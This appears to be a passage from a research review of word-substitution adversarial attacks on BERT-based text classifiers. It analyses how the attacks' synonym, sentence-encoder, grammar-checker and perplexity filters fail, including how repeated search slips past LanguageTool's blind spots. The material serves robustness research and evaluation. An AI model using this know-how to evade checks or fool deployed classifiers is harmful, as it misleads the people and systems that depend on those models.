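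The program that assigned the senses can make mistakes, which may put a good synonym in the wrong group. WordNet also splits senses more finely than some readers would. For example, "I highly advocate it" counts as a wrong-sense substitution, though many people would accept it as a recommendation. The true share of acceptable synonyms could therefore be above 20%. But the rate was almost the same against three other victim models, and errors in sense assignment do not explain "bailiwick".

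Chiang and Lee then examined the vectors and BERT. They took the words that TextFooler had replaced in its attacks on AG's News and generated 30 candidates for each word by three methods, before any filtering. The table shows what an average set of 30 contained.

| Source of candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Forms of the same word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
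| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

By this count, the vectors supply one right-sense synonym in about 136 candidates, and BERT with the word hidden supplies one in 375. Leaving the word visible helps, as Li and colleagues expected, but only raises the figure to one in 214. (Chiang and Lee attribute the hidden-word method to BERT-Attack and the visible-word method to BAE. The papers that introduced the attacks describe the reverse, so the last row is the one that applies to BERT-Attack.)

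A headline about a "Second Private Team" planning a space flight shows where the other candidates come from. For "private", the words with nearby vectors include "confidentiality", "camera", "clandestine" and "soldier". The list mixes related terms with different senses of the word, since a private is a soldier and a court that sits in private sits in camera. When "private" is hidden, BERT predicts "google", "my", "facebook" and "baltimore". "Second Baltimore Team" works as a headline but refers to a different team.

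The count for the vectors may be somewhat too low, because Chiang and Lee describe reducing BERT's predictions to their dictionary forms before the comparison but describe no such step for the vectors. Without it, "defines" could be missed as a synonym of one sense of "sets", since a dictionary lists it as "define". Even if a correction tripled the count, fewer than one candidate in 30 would be a synonym in the right sense.

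The filters evidently did not remove the poor candidates. Among the replacements in TextFooler's successful attacks on the same kind of classifier, all of which had passed every check, 0.8% were right-sense synonyms, 3.3% were wrong-sense synonyms and 5.0% were forms of the same word. The remaining 90.9% belonged to none of these groups, about the same share as in the unfiltered candidate sets.

### Can a similarity threshold pick out the synonyms?

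A threshold on word similarity works only if good replacements score higher than bad ones. Chiang and Lee tested this with the counter-fitted vectors. They mixed synonyms that matched the original word's sense in context with one other type of word at a time, then measured how well a threshold on cosine similarity to the original word separated the two groups.

The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of all right-sense synonyms that the filter accepts. A high threshold may accept only a few words, all of them right-sense synonyms, which gives high precision and low recall. Lowering the threshold lets in more synonyms but also more of the other words. Plotting precision against recall for every possible threshold produces a curve, and the area under it summarises the filter's performance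 in one number. An area of 1 means that some threshold perfectly separates right-sense synonyms from the other words.

| Right-sense synonyms mixed with | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Wrong-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
| Forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The result for antonyms is impressive, but it partly reflects a shared source. Counter-fitting pushes antonym pairs apart, and Mrkšić and colleagues took many of those pairs from WordNet, where Chiang and Lee also got their test antonyms. The score shows that counter-fitting works on the pairs it was given, but it is weaker evidence about words that become opposites in a particular sentence. For example, Morris and colleagues print a successful TextFooler attack that changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals". "Terribly"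 turned praise into an insult, and "jointed" is a synonym of "articulated" when it describes a bus or a skeleton, but not a portrayal.

The low score for wrong-sense synonyms follows from the design of the vectors. Each word has only one vector, whatever it means in a given sentence, so the cosine similarity between "recommend" and "urge" is the same in a film review as in travel advice. Any threshold that accepts "urge" as a substitute in one must accept it in the other. Separating the senses would require a check that considers the sentence, but when Chiang and Lee tried one such check, the Universal Sentence Encoder, it scored right-sense and wrong-sense synonyms about equally.

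A filter that guesses at random scores the share of right-sense synonyms in the mixture, so the 0.5 that Chiang and Lee use as the chance score is correct only if the two groups are equally large. WordNet's sets contain far more wrong-sense synonyms than right-sense ones, so unless the groups were balanced, 0.627 could be further above chance than it seems. For the same reason, the 0.433 for forms of the same word does not prove by itself that those forms are closer to the original than its synonyms are. Chiang and Lee draw that conclusion, and how attacks behave under a stricter threshold is separate evidence for it.

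### Why a higher threshold favours inflected forms

If "recommends" is closer to "recommend" than "commend" is, raising the minimum similarity removes "commend" first. A high enough minimum leaves mainly plurals, other tenses and related nouns as substitutes.

Morris and colleagues built TFAdjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler, and wanted its word-similarity threshold to agree with human judgement. They showed people pairs of words, asked whether replacing the first with the second would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to raise the minimum similarity from 0.5 to 0.9. They also tightened the sentence-level check and added a grammar checker. Together, these changes reduced the attack's success rate from over 80% to under 20%. Chiang and Lee compared the replacements in TFAdjusted's successful attacks on BERT with those made by the original TextFooler.

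| Type of replacement on AG's News | TextFooler | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym, right sense | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| Synonym, wrong sense | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| Form of the same word | 5.0% | 43.2% |
| Anything else | 90.9% | 42.9% |

The stricter rules removed many bad replacements. The share of right-sense synonyms rose fivefold but stayed below one replacement in twenty, while the share of inflected and derived forms rose almost ninefold. For example, "Vote" became "Voted" in a headline about a "Chavez Recall Vote", and "world oil market" became "world oil marketed".

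The part-of-speech check, as Morris and colleagues implemented it in TextAttack, does not stop such changes. It uses broad categories such as noun and verb, which ignore number and tense, and it explicitly allows nouns and verbs to replace each other, so "vote" can become "voted". The grammar checker also let many wrong verb forms through.

Readers can usually recover the meaning easily after these edits. Morris and colleagues open with an example in which BERT changed its classification of "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" when "film" became "films". The review is still negative, so the example meets the standard of label preservation, and it reveals a real weakness in the classifier. But that weakness is sensitivity to inflection, not the failure to recognise synonyms that the attack was supposed to test.

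### Is WordNet the right standard?

Most of Chiang and Lee's figures rely on WordNet to determine which words are synonyms. They concede that a listed synonym can still be wrong for its sentence, for instance because it doesn't go with the neighbouring words. They treat being listed as a minimum requirement because they consider a word that isn't a synonym unlikely to preserve the meaning. On this view, nearly all of the 27 candidates out of 30 that fall into "everything else" are useless. Chiang and Lee print examples but did not ask people to rate them.

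Requiring synonyms is too strict in some cases. BERT suggested "announces" as one replacement for "sets" in the headline's "Sets Launch Date". The two words are not synonyms, since a team can set a date and keep it secret, but a news headline with either word reports much the same event. "Terrible" is stronger than "poor", so they are not synonyms either, but changing "the service was poor" to "the service was terrible" keeps both the complaint and the label. Such substitutes are most common where the text already limits what the writer can mean, which is why context-based candidates seemed attractive.

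Hauser and colleagues provide a rough check, because they asked people about individual replacements without consulting WordNet. For each of four attacks, crowdworkers rated 100 word pairs in isolation and 100 replacements in a short piece of the surrounding text. They rated their agreement that the change preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 7, and Hauser and colleagues counted the replacements with an average rating above 5 ("somewhat agree").

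With the context visible, 24 of TextFooler's 100 replacements passed. In Chiang and Lee's analysis, WordNet synonyms of any sense and forms of the same word together made up only 9% of TextFooler's replacements. Even if readers had accepted all of those, at least 15 of the 24 would have to come from the group that Chiang and Lee consider mostly unrelated. The two samples differ, and 100 replacements is a small number, but a gap this large suggests that WordNet misses a fair number of acceptable substitutes.

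The two methods give much closer results for PWWS. According to WordNet, 16% to 20% of its replacements were synonyms in the right sense, and readers accepted 13 out of 100. The average rating for PWWS also fell from 3.83 for isolated pairs to 2.70 in context, the largest drop of any attack. One would expect this if the words were often synonyms in general but wrong for the sentence. The drop also exposes a weakness in how Morris and colleagues arrived at 0.9, because people who rate two words in isolation can imagine whichever sense makes them match.

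The attacks based on masked language models did worst. Readers accepted 7 of BERT-Attack's 100 replacements and 3 of BAE's, even though the readers saw the context that these attacks use to choose words.

Hauser and colleagues found that readers were more likely to accept a replacement the higher its cosine similarity to the original word. They objected to the 0.9 threshold because it would also discard lower-scoring replacements that readers had accepted. TextFooler's candidates look better when judged by readers than in Chiang and Lee's WordNet-based count, but about three quarters of the replacements that passed all of TextFooler's filters still scored below "somewhat agree".

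## Can sentence encoders detect a change of meaning?

A word-similarity rule cannot detect when a word is wrong in context, so many word-substitution attacks also require the original and edited texts to have similar enough sentence-encoder vectors. BERT-Attack and BAE set no minimum similarity between the words themselves, so this is their main check on meaning.

### What an encoder learns

The usual encoder is the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which Google released in 2018. Its developers trained it to produce vectors that are useful for several tasks at once: predicting the sentences around a given sentence, matching messages to their replies, and classifying the sentence pairs of SNLI. Sentences about the same subject tend to have similar neighbours and replies, so their vectors end up close together.

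This makes the encoder useful for recognising when two differently worded questions mean the same thing. An attack poses nearly the opposite problem, because the two texts share most of their words and any change of meaning comes from the few that differ. Chiang and Lee note that most sentence encoders are not trained to tell such texts apart.

### How strict are the thresholds?

The table lists the minimum scores in common versions of the attacks. The third column gives the widest angle that each minimum allows between the two vectors.

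| Attack | Minimum cosine similarity | Widest angle | Text compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 0.2 | 78° | Whole text |
| CLARE | 0.7 | 46° | 15 words |
| TextFooler | 0.878 | 29° | 15 words |
| A2T | 0.9 | 26° | 15 words |
| BAE | 0.936 | 21° | 15 words |
| TFAdjusted | 0.98 | 11° | 15 words |

A2T's figure is not strictly comparable with the others, because A2T uses DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, further trained on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Models spread their scores differently, so a minimum score of 0.9 can be stricter with one model than with another.

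BERT-Attack's minimum similarity of 0.2 is so low that the two vectors can be close to unrelated. TextAttack's developers settled on 0.2 because they wanted one fixed value. According to correspondence quoted in TextAttack's code, Li and colleagues instead generated all their examples first and then removed those with low scores, using a minimum of 0.4 to 0.7 for datasets like IMDB and 0 to 0.2 for datasets like MultiNLI. The same correspondence includes the remark that the USE score "is not a golden metric".

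The figures for TextFooler and BAE go back to a slip in a formula. Some programs measure similarity by the angle θ between two vectors instead of its cosine:

angular similarity = 1 − θ/π, where θ = arccos(cosine similarity)

With θ in radians, this gives 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0.5 for vectors at right angles and 0 for opposite ones. A comment in the TextAttack code explains that TextFooler's program left out the division by π. It computed 1 − θ and required a result of at least 0.5, which leads to the following limits:

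1 − θ ≥ 0.5, so θ ≤ 0.5 radians, or about 28.6°

cosine similarity ≥ cos(0.5) ≈ 0.878

angular similarity ≥ 1 − 0.5/π ≈ 0.841

So 0.841 and 0.878 are the same requirement on two scales. Omitting the division by π made the filter much stricter. With it, a minimum of 0.5 would have allowed any angle up to 90°, which is a cosine of 0.

BAE's program builds on TextFooler's and requires a similarity score of at least 0.8. On the faulty scale this means θ ≤ 0.2 radians, which is an angular similarity of 0.936 or a cosine of 0.980. TextAttack correctly calculates the 0.936 but uses it as a cosine threshold, so its version of BAE allows an angle of about 21° instead of the original 11°. Hauser and colleagues ran their attacks through TextAttack, so their BAE results are for the looser version.

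### Windows and moving targets

Changing one word in a 215-word review barely changes the review's vector. TextFooler and BAE therefore compare only 15 words, the changed word and seven on each side. This makes the check stricter on long texts, and Chiang and Lee found that scores were even higher when they compared whole texts. But each 15-word comparison covers only the latest change and the words around it, so the attack can finish without comparing the whole edited text with the original.

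Short texts are largely exempt from the check. In TextAttack's *Sentence Encoder Class*, the comparison code, an option gives a score of 1 to any text shorter than the window, and the library's versions of TextFooler and BAE use this option. One of BAE's authors said that the original program had a similar rule, requiring a score of only 0.1 for short inputs, and that this accepted almost everything. The SNLI sentences that attackers edit average eight words. If only the edited sentence counts towards the length, the encoder rejected very few edits on that dataset.

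TextFooler also compares each new version of the text with the previous version, which already contains all the earlier substitutions, and not with the original. (Chiang and Lee list it as comparing with the original, but the algorithm that Jin and colleagues published and TextAttack's code both use the previous version.) Each step may turn the vector by up to 28.6°. If two steps turned it in the same direction, the text could end up 57° from the original, with a cosine of 0.54, and a third step could bring the cosine down to 0.07. Real substitutions will not all turn the vector in exactly the same direction, but the rule does not prevent the text from drifting away from the original.

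Hauser and colleagues measured how much this matters by attacking BERT with three versions of TextFooler.

| Encoder check | Success on AG's News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| Minimum 0.878, compared with the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Minimum 0.878, compared with the original | 24.9% | 49.2% |

TextFooler's encoder check, as published, stopped hardly any attacks. When Hauser and colleagues kept the same threshold but compared each altered text with the original, the attack's success rate on AG's News fell by 60 percentage points. Most of its successes there evidently depended on changing the original more than the stated minimum similarity suggests.

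TextFooler's own results may not show the same drift, because the similarities it reports may not be cosines. Jin and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.57 between the original and final texts on AG's News with BERT as the victim. If that is a cosine, it is far below 0.878, and two large steps could produce it. But although they describe their filter as using cosine similarity, their program computed 1 − θ. If they calculated the final averages with the same function, 0.57 means an angle of 0.43 radians and a cosine of about 0.91.

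The rest of their results fit this reading. Their averages for the classification datasets are all above 0.5, the filter's minimum on the faulty scale, and the lowest is 0.57 for AG's News. The average for BERT on SNLI is only 0.45, but those texts are short enough that the filter's normal minimum does not apply. This reading is an inference from the numbers, since Jin and colleagues do not name the scale. The experiment by Hauser and colleagues is much better evidence of drift than the 0.57.

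### Synonyms, antonyms and random words

Comparing with the original text helps only if the similarity score falls when the meaning changes. Chiang and Lee tested this on AG's News texts that TextFooler had successfully attacked. They shuffled the positions where TextFooler had replaced words, then put new words in the first one, the first two, and so on up to ten. All the new words in a text were of the same type, one of the six from their test of word similarity: right-sense synonyms, wrong-sense synonyms, antonyms, other forms of the same word, random common words and random rare words.

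They then measured the USE similarity to the original within the usual 15-word window. The average score fell as they replaced more words. Replacing words with other forms of the same word gave the highest scores. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, however many words were replaced, and matching the synonyms to the right sense made no difference. When the replacements were random common words, the average was still roughly 0.80 or above.

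The scores also varied widely around their averages. For a given number of replacements, the scores of the six types overlapped so much that no threshold could separate the good substitutions from the bad. Other sentence encoders gave similar results.

TextFooler makes this worse by comparing each new version with the previous one instead of the original. Each comparison then involves only one new word, and scores are highest for such small edits. A text with ten random words may score below 0.878 against the original even though each of the ten steps passes easily.

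This result is another reason to doubt that the 0.57 was a cosine similarity. TextFooler changes about nine words in an average AG's News text, and ten random common words still leave the score near 0.80. The comparison is not exact, because TextFooler's replacements tend to be rare words, which might lower the score more.

Chiang and Lee again relied on WordNet instead of readers. This matters little for the random words but more for the antonyms, since replacing a word with its opposite does not always change what a news item reports. Still, a filter that rates "rise" and "fall" as equally good substitutes for "climb" does not measure whether a substitution preserves meaning, as the attacks require.

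### Attacking the encoder itself

An attack with a similarity filter involves two models, the victim model and the sentence encoder, and either can be wrong. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) calls an adversarial example first-order if it keeps its meaning and causes the victim model to make a wrong prediction, and second-order if its meaning changes but the encoder still gives it a passing score, regardless of the victim model's prediction. If a second-order example also changes the victim model's prediction, the attack program records a success even though only the encoder was wrong.

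Morris illustrates this with an entailment model that correctly predicts that the premise "Two bearded men sit side by side" entails the hypothesis "Two men are sitting down". Two substitutions change the hypothesis to "Two women are standing down", and the model correctly predicts, with 99.9% confidence, that it contradicts the premise. But the USE similarity is 0.93, so the edit would pass TextFooler's minimum of 0.878 and only just miss BAE's 0.936.

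To find such cases systematically, Morris reversed the usual attack, using a program that replaces words with antonyms from WordNet and searches for a text in which at least three words have changed but the similarity is still at least ε. The program uses GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to reject antonyms that are much less likely in context than the original word. A second program looks for first-order examples by attacking a classifier with WordNet synonyms under the same GPT-2 rule and minimum similarity.

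Morris ran both programs at many values of ε and plotted the success rate of the first-order attack against that of the second-order attack. A good filter admits many first-order examples before it admits second-order ones. The area under this curve, divided by the product of the two highest success rates, gives a score from 0 to 1. In Morris's toy example, the area is 0.105 and the highest success rates are 0.7 and 0.3, so the score is 0.105 / 0.21 = 0.5. A filter that admitted every second-order example at the same threshold would score 0.

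The experiment compared USE with BERTScore, which matches words between two texts by comparing their context-dependent vectors. The table gives the range over three victim models (BERT and two smaller variants). SST-2 is another collection of film-review sentences and phrases.

| Dataset | USE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.68–0.73 | 0.57–0.59 |
| SST-2 | 0.42–0.51 | 0.29–0.41 |
| MR | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.45 |

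USE did better in all nine comparisons, though for BERT on MR the scores were 0.383 and 0.382, and each attack used only 100 texts. In the abstract, Morris calls USE an effective constraint, but later in the paper concedes that neither model scored especially high.

Morris also found first-order examples more than twice as often as second-order ones at any given threshold, and suggests that most examples found by attacks may therefore be first-order. That doesn't follow, because the two programs had different tasks. The antonym program's task was harder, since it had to change at least three words and many words have no listed antonym. Morris also assumes, in counting first-order examples, that swapping in a WordNet synonym preserves the meaning. Most of the WordNet synonyms that PWWS swaps in belong to the wrong sense, so some of Morris's first-order examples were probably second-order by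 his own definition.

One example found by the antonym program also shows how little we can infer about the label from the similarity score. The original review concedes that the film "may please those who love movies that blare with pop songs" but predicts that young science fiction fans will leave in disgust. The program changed "please" to "displease", "love" to "hate" and "young" to "old", and the edited review had a similarity of 0.92 to the original. It now makes different claims about different people, but it is still negative, and the classifier still labelled it negative.

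### Would a different score do better?

It is odd that BERTScore did poorly as a filter, because it beat USE in a simpler test in the same paper. Morris tested how well each score separates pairs of texts with the same meaning from pairs with different meanings. He used the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random same-meaning pair scores higher than a random different-meaning pair. Random guessing would give 0.5.

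| Pairs of texts | USE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 0.827 | 0.764 |
| PAWS, pairs with mostly the same words | 0.608 | 0.662 |
| SNLI sentences edited with synonyms or antonyms | 0.635 | 0.710 |

Sentence encoders suit the task in the first row, since people ask the same question in different words. In the other two rows, the texts share most of their words, as they do in an attack, and USE performs much closer to chance. For the last row, Morris replaced 10% to 50% of the words in 1,000 SNLI sentences, using synonyms in some versions and antonyms in others. USE scored the synonym version of one sentence higher than the antonym version of another only about 64% of the time.

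Morris's explanation is that BERTScore may be better at detecting changes of one or two words, and USE at detecting larger ones. The antonym attack required at least three changes, which would favour USE. Word-substitution attacks make both small and large changes, so neither result shows which score is the better filter for these attacks.

Michel and colleagues compared chrF, BLEU and METEOR with human judgement and chose chrF for their translation tests. BLEU counts the short sequences of words that two texts share, and METEOR also gives credit for synonyms and related forms. Annotators rated 900 pairs of French sentences, each pair made up of an original and a version with one to three substitutions, from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (the same meaning in well-formed language). They also rated 1,200 pairs of English translations. Two people rated each pair, and a third decided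 when they disagreed. The table shows how closely each score correlated with the ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Score | French sentences | English translations |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.415 | 0.357 |
| METEOR | 0.440 | 0.478 |
| chrF | 0.586 | 0.497 |

chrF was clearly ahead in French. In English its lead over METEOR was too small to be statistically significant. The French set included misspellings, which favour chrF, but for substitutions by words with nearby vectors, the edits most like TextFooler's, chrF still came first, with 0.606 against 0.584 for METEOR and 0.534 for BLEU.

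A correlation of 0.586 means that chrF accounts for about a third of the variation in the ratings. Michel and colleagues also report that 90% of the French pairs rated 4 or 5 scored above 78 out of 100. A threshold of 78 would therefore keep most of the good edits, but the 90% figure doesn't show how many bad ones would also pass. Some certainly would, because "happy" and "unhappy" share most of their letters. Michel and colleagues did not include a sentence encoder, so their results don't show whether chrF would filter better than USE.

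Chiang and Lee recommend encoders that are more sensitive to replaced words, such as DiffCSE, a 2022 model that can distinguish sentences with tiny differences. But a filter must also separate replacements that change the meaning from those that don't. An encoder that reacted equally to every replacement would reject changing "totally" to "fully" as well as "best" to "worst". Chiang and Lee also advise researchers to test their filters on the strange sentences that attacks produce before relying on them. Some researchers have since used language models as judges instead.

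### Higher scores do improve the odds

The encoder's score still has some value. Hauser and colleagues took the 400 replacements that people had rated in context, grouped them by similarity into bands 0.05 wide, and calculated the share in each band with an average rating above 5 out of 7. The share rose strongly with the USE score, as it did with the cosine similarity between the original word and its replacement.

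Hauser and colleagues warn that their plots do not separate the effects of the two scores, which tend to rise together. Part of the sentence score's apparent success may therefore come from the word score. The plots also pool four attacks. But unlike Chiang and Lee's experiment and Morris's, they are based on people's ratings of edits made by real attacks, and they are the best evidence that raising a threshold removes more bad edits than good ones.

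A useful score can still leave mostly bad edits when few of the candidates are good. Suppose 5% of an attack's candidates preserve the meaning, and a filter based on the score accepts 80% of those and 40% of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, it would accept 40 good ones and 380 bad ones. The share of good candidates would almost double, from 5% to just under 10%.

BAE comes close to this situation because it takes its candidates from BERT's predictions, which contain very few synonyms. In experiments by Hauser and colleagues on AG's News, BAE succeeded against only 14% of texts, while BERT-Attack, which uses similar candidates and a far lower sentence-similarity threshold, succeeded against 79%. BAE's high threshold evidently blocked many edits. Yet readers accepted very few of the BAE replacements that passed it, and the share they accepted was no larger than for BERT-Attack.

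## Can software check grammar and fluency?

Sentence encoders give their highest scores to replacements like "voted" for "vote", which hardly change the meaning but often break the grammar. An attack meant to produce natural text therefore needs a separate check. Researchers have used part-of-speech filters, rule-based grammar checkers, language-model perplexity, and classifiers that judge whether a sentence is acceptable English.

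### Part-of-speech filters

The simplest check requires the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one. Jin and colleagues included it in TextFooler so that grammar would be "mostly maintained". A program called a tagger labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. In TextAttack's version, the tagger labels the old word and then the new one in the same position, with up to four words of context before it and three after.

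Because the labels ignore number and tense, this filter allows "I can't compares". It also depends on correct labels. TextFooler turned "A grating, emaciated flick" into "A grates, lanky flick", although "grating" is an adjective there and "grates" cannot be one. The tagger probably labeled "grating" as a verb or a noun, which it can be in other sentences. The filter compares each new word with the one it replaces, so it cannot check words that an attack inserts.

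### Rule-based checkers

LanguageTool is an open-source proofreading program with thousands of hand-written rules for English. According to Morris and colleagues, it also uses statistics to find unusual word sequences and a language model to find commonly confused words. One of its rules looks for "a" or "an" before a plural noun. Such a rule finds only the pattern it describes, and the people who write the rules presumably think of the mistakes that human writers make.

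TextAttack uses LanguageTool to count the errors in the original and edited texts, and by default it rejects an edit if the count goes up. Comparing the two counts makes sense because customer reviews often already contain errors. But the filter compares only totals. If LanguageTool flags an unusual surname as a misspelling, for example, replacing the surname with a dictionary word lowers the count by one, and the attack can then introduce a real error elsewhere.

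### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) gives the usual formula:

PPL = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1}) )

T is the number of words (in practice, often pieces of words), and p is the probability the model assigns to each word given the words before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words.

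A low probability can result from an error or from a rare word. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) illustrates this with two correct sentences, one about a citizen of France and one about a citizen of Tuvalu. The table adds an ungrammatical sentence and invented probabilities. Every word not listed has a probability of 0.1.

| Sentence | Word that differs | Its probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
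| He is a citizen of France. | None | 0.1 | 10.0 |
| He is a citizen of Tuvalu. | Tuvalu | 0.0001 | 31.6 |
| He are a citizen of France. | are | 0.001 | 21.5 |

A filter that rejected everything above 25 would accept "He are a citizen of France" and reject the correct sentence about Tuvalu.

A score called SLOR corrects for this by subtracting how rare the words are in general:

SLOR(S) = (1/|S|) · (ln p_M(S) − ln p_u(S))

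Here |S| is the length of the sentence, p_M(S) is the probability the language model gives it, and p_u(S) is the product of its words' overall frequencies. If "France" is a thousand times as frequent as "Tuvalu", the two correct sentences get the same score. "He are" still scores badly, because "are" is a common word to which the model gives a low probability in that position.

Correcting perplexity for rare words matters for word-substitution attacks because their replacements tend to be rare. Whether the correction is an improvement depends on the purpose of the check. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is grammatical but not something a reviewer would write. Flagging the phrase for high perplexity would be a mistake in a grammar check but reasonable in a check for naturalness, and the correction would make the second check less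 sensitive to such phrases.

Another problem is that perplexity is an average over all the words in a text, so one unlikely word raises it less in a longer text. In the six-word sentence, one word with a probability of 0.0001 raised the perplexity from 10 to 31.6. In a 215-word review, the average length for IMDB, the same word would raise it from 10 to 10.3.

### Classifiers of acceptability

A classifier can also learn from examples to judge sentences. The usual training data is CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, which *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018) introduced. It contains over 10,000 example sentences from the linguistics literature, most of them labelled with the judgements of the linguists who published them.

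These sentences differ from attacked reviews and headlines. The compilers replaced any word outside the 100,000 most frequent in a large British corpus, so "unscrews" became "detaches" in one sentence. They also completed fragments, which are common in film reviews and headlines. A BERT-large classifier trained on CoLA for *RoMe* (2022), a method for scoring generated text, reached 80.6% accuracy on test sentences from sources outside its training data. It therefore misjudged about one in five sentences, even though linguists had written or selected them.

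Attacked text can be much harder. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, planned to measure fluency with a BERT acceptability classifier, but gave it up because it rated word salad as very acceptable. The word salad came from FGVM, an attack that shifts word vectors and then substitutes the nearest real words. They used a language model called XLNet instead, and scored each text s by its log-probability, adjusted for length:

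log P(s) / ((5 + |s|) / 6)^0.8

They then subtracted the original text's score from the edited text's score, so a negative result means the edit made the text less fluent. For three attacks on short Yelp reviews, they also asked crowdworkers how naturally the texts read. The table compares attacks that lowered the classifier's accuracy to similar levels, between 73% and 76%.

| Attack | Change in XLNet score | Texts that read naturally, according to people |
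|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | −2.9 | 74% |
| HotFlip | −7.8 | 48% |
| TYC | −20.7 | 28% |

The two measures rank the attacks in the same order, and Xu and colleagues consider the score a solid measure of fluency. However, people judged only 50 texts from each of the three best attacks. The score was less convincing for DeepFool, which the survey left out. Against one classifier, DeepFool's texts shared almost no word sequences with the originals (a BLEU score of 2.9 out of 100), and Xu and colleagues describe its output as incoherent. Yet XLNet's score for these texts was +0.5, which means slightly more acceptable than the originals.

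TextAttack's filter based on a CoLA classifier also fails when the original text is a single sentence that the classifier labels unacceptable. The code splits the original and edited texts into sentences, counts how many the classifier labels acceptable in each, and rejects the edit if the count falls by more than a set amount. In this case the original count is zero and cannot fall, so the filter accepts every edit.

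### The errors that attacks introduce

Morris and colleagues ran LanguageTool on the texts produced by two attacks. It found more errors than in the original text for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of the genetic attack's. TextFooler's rate was 61.2% on Yelp, 52.8% on IMDB and 28.3% on MR. The number of substitutions probably explains most of the difference between datasets. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, TextFooler replaced about 21 words in an average Yelp review, 13 in an IMDB review and 3 in an MR review, and each replacement can introduce an error.

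Many of these errors are ones people rarely make. The table lists seven kinds that were at least ten times as common in the edited texts as in the originals. The counts cover 3,115 texts from the two attacks.

| Error | In the originals | After the attack | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb form after "to" | 2 | 123 | "want to knew" |
| Pronoun and "-ing" form without "are" or "were" | 3 | 112 | "while we wanting" |
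| "A" before a plural | 20 | 294 | "a grates, lanky flick" |
| Wrong verb form after a word like "can't" | 25 | 328 | "i can't compares friday after next" |
| Noun directly after "it" | 6 | 73 | "it game like a readings" |
| No verb after a word like "can" | 4 | 46 | "we can appreciative it anyway" |
| Wrong verb form after "they" | 7 | 78 | "they does a ok operating" |

Together, these errors rose from 67 to 1,054. An attack inserts a word from its candidate set without changing the word's form to suit the sentence, as a fluent writer would. LanguageTool's suggested corrections also show that its rules consider little of the sentence. For "a grates", it suggests "a grate", "a gratis" or "grates", none of which restores the adjective.

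Morris and colleagues say in their abstract that 38% of perturbations introduce grammatical errors. That is also the average of LanguageTool's results for TextFooler on five datasets, the three above plus SNLI and MultiNLI. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, a study of clinical language models, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) wrongly cite the 38% as the share of perturbations that changed the meaning. The figure covers only grammar, and Morris and colleagues assessed meaning separately, by asking people. Elsewhere, Alkaeed and colleagues attribute two different figures to the same study, 10% to 15% for changed meaning and 45% for grammatical errors. The 45% does not match Morris and colleagues' results either.

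### The verb-form test

The counts above include only the errors that LanguageTool can detect. Chiang and Lee tested how many it misses. They suspected that it missed some because TFAdjusted, the version of TextFooler that uses LanguageTool as a filter, often produced wrong verb forms.

They took 1,039 texts from AG's News in which LanguageTool reported no errors and changed the verbs by three rules:

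- A third-person singular present form loses its ending, so "misses" becomes "miss".
- A past-tense form becomes an "-ing" form, so "won" becomes "winning".
- Any other form becomes third-person singular, so "hire" becomes "hires".

In a test that corrupted an average of 4.37 verbs per text, LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors per text, fewer than one for every four corrupted verbs. It flagged no errors in "IBM to hires even more new workers" or "plans to has its biggest headcount".

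Chiang and Lee exaggerate slightly when they say that their rules always make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. In one of their examples, "set a world record" becomes "sets a world record", which would be grammatical in a sports report if the rest of the sentence were in the present tense. A single report from LanguageTool might also cover two neighbouring errors. But neither point comes close to explaining a gap of more than three errors per text.

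### How a search finds the blind spots

An attack that uses a grammar checker as a filter submits one version of a text after another until one passes and also fools the victim model, whereas a proofreader checks a text once. Suppose the checker catches 90% of ungrammatical edits and the attack tries 20 of them. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

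A real checker's misses are not independent, which helps the attacker. If a checker regularly overlooks wrong verb endings, an attacker can get past it in nearly every sentence with a verb. TFAdjusted's high word-similarity threshold also favours replacing a word with another of its inflected forms, an edit that LanguageTool tends to miss. In Chiang and Lee's view, the attack exposes weaknesses in both LanguageTool and the classifier.

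Morris and colleagues report that none of TFAdjusted's texts contain new grammatical errors, but this result was guaranteed because they checked the texts with LanguageTool, and the attack already discards every text in which LanguageTool finds more errors than in the original. The filter may also have blocked few attacks, since removing it raised the success rate by less than two percentage points on each dataset.

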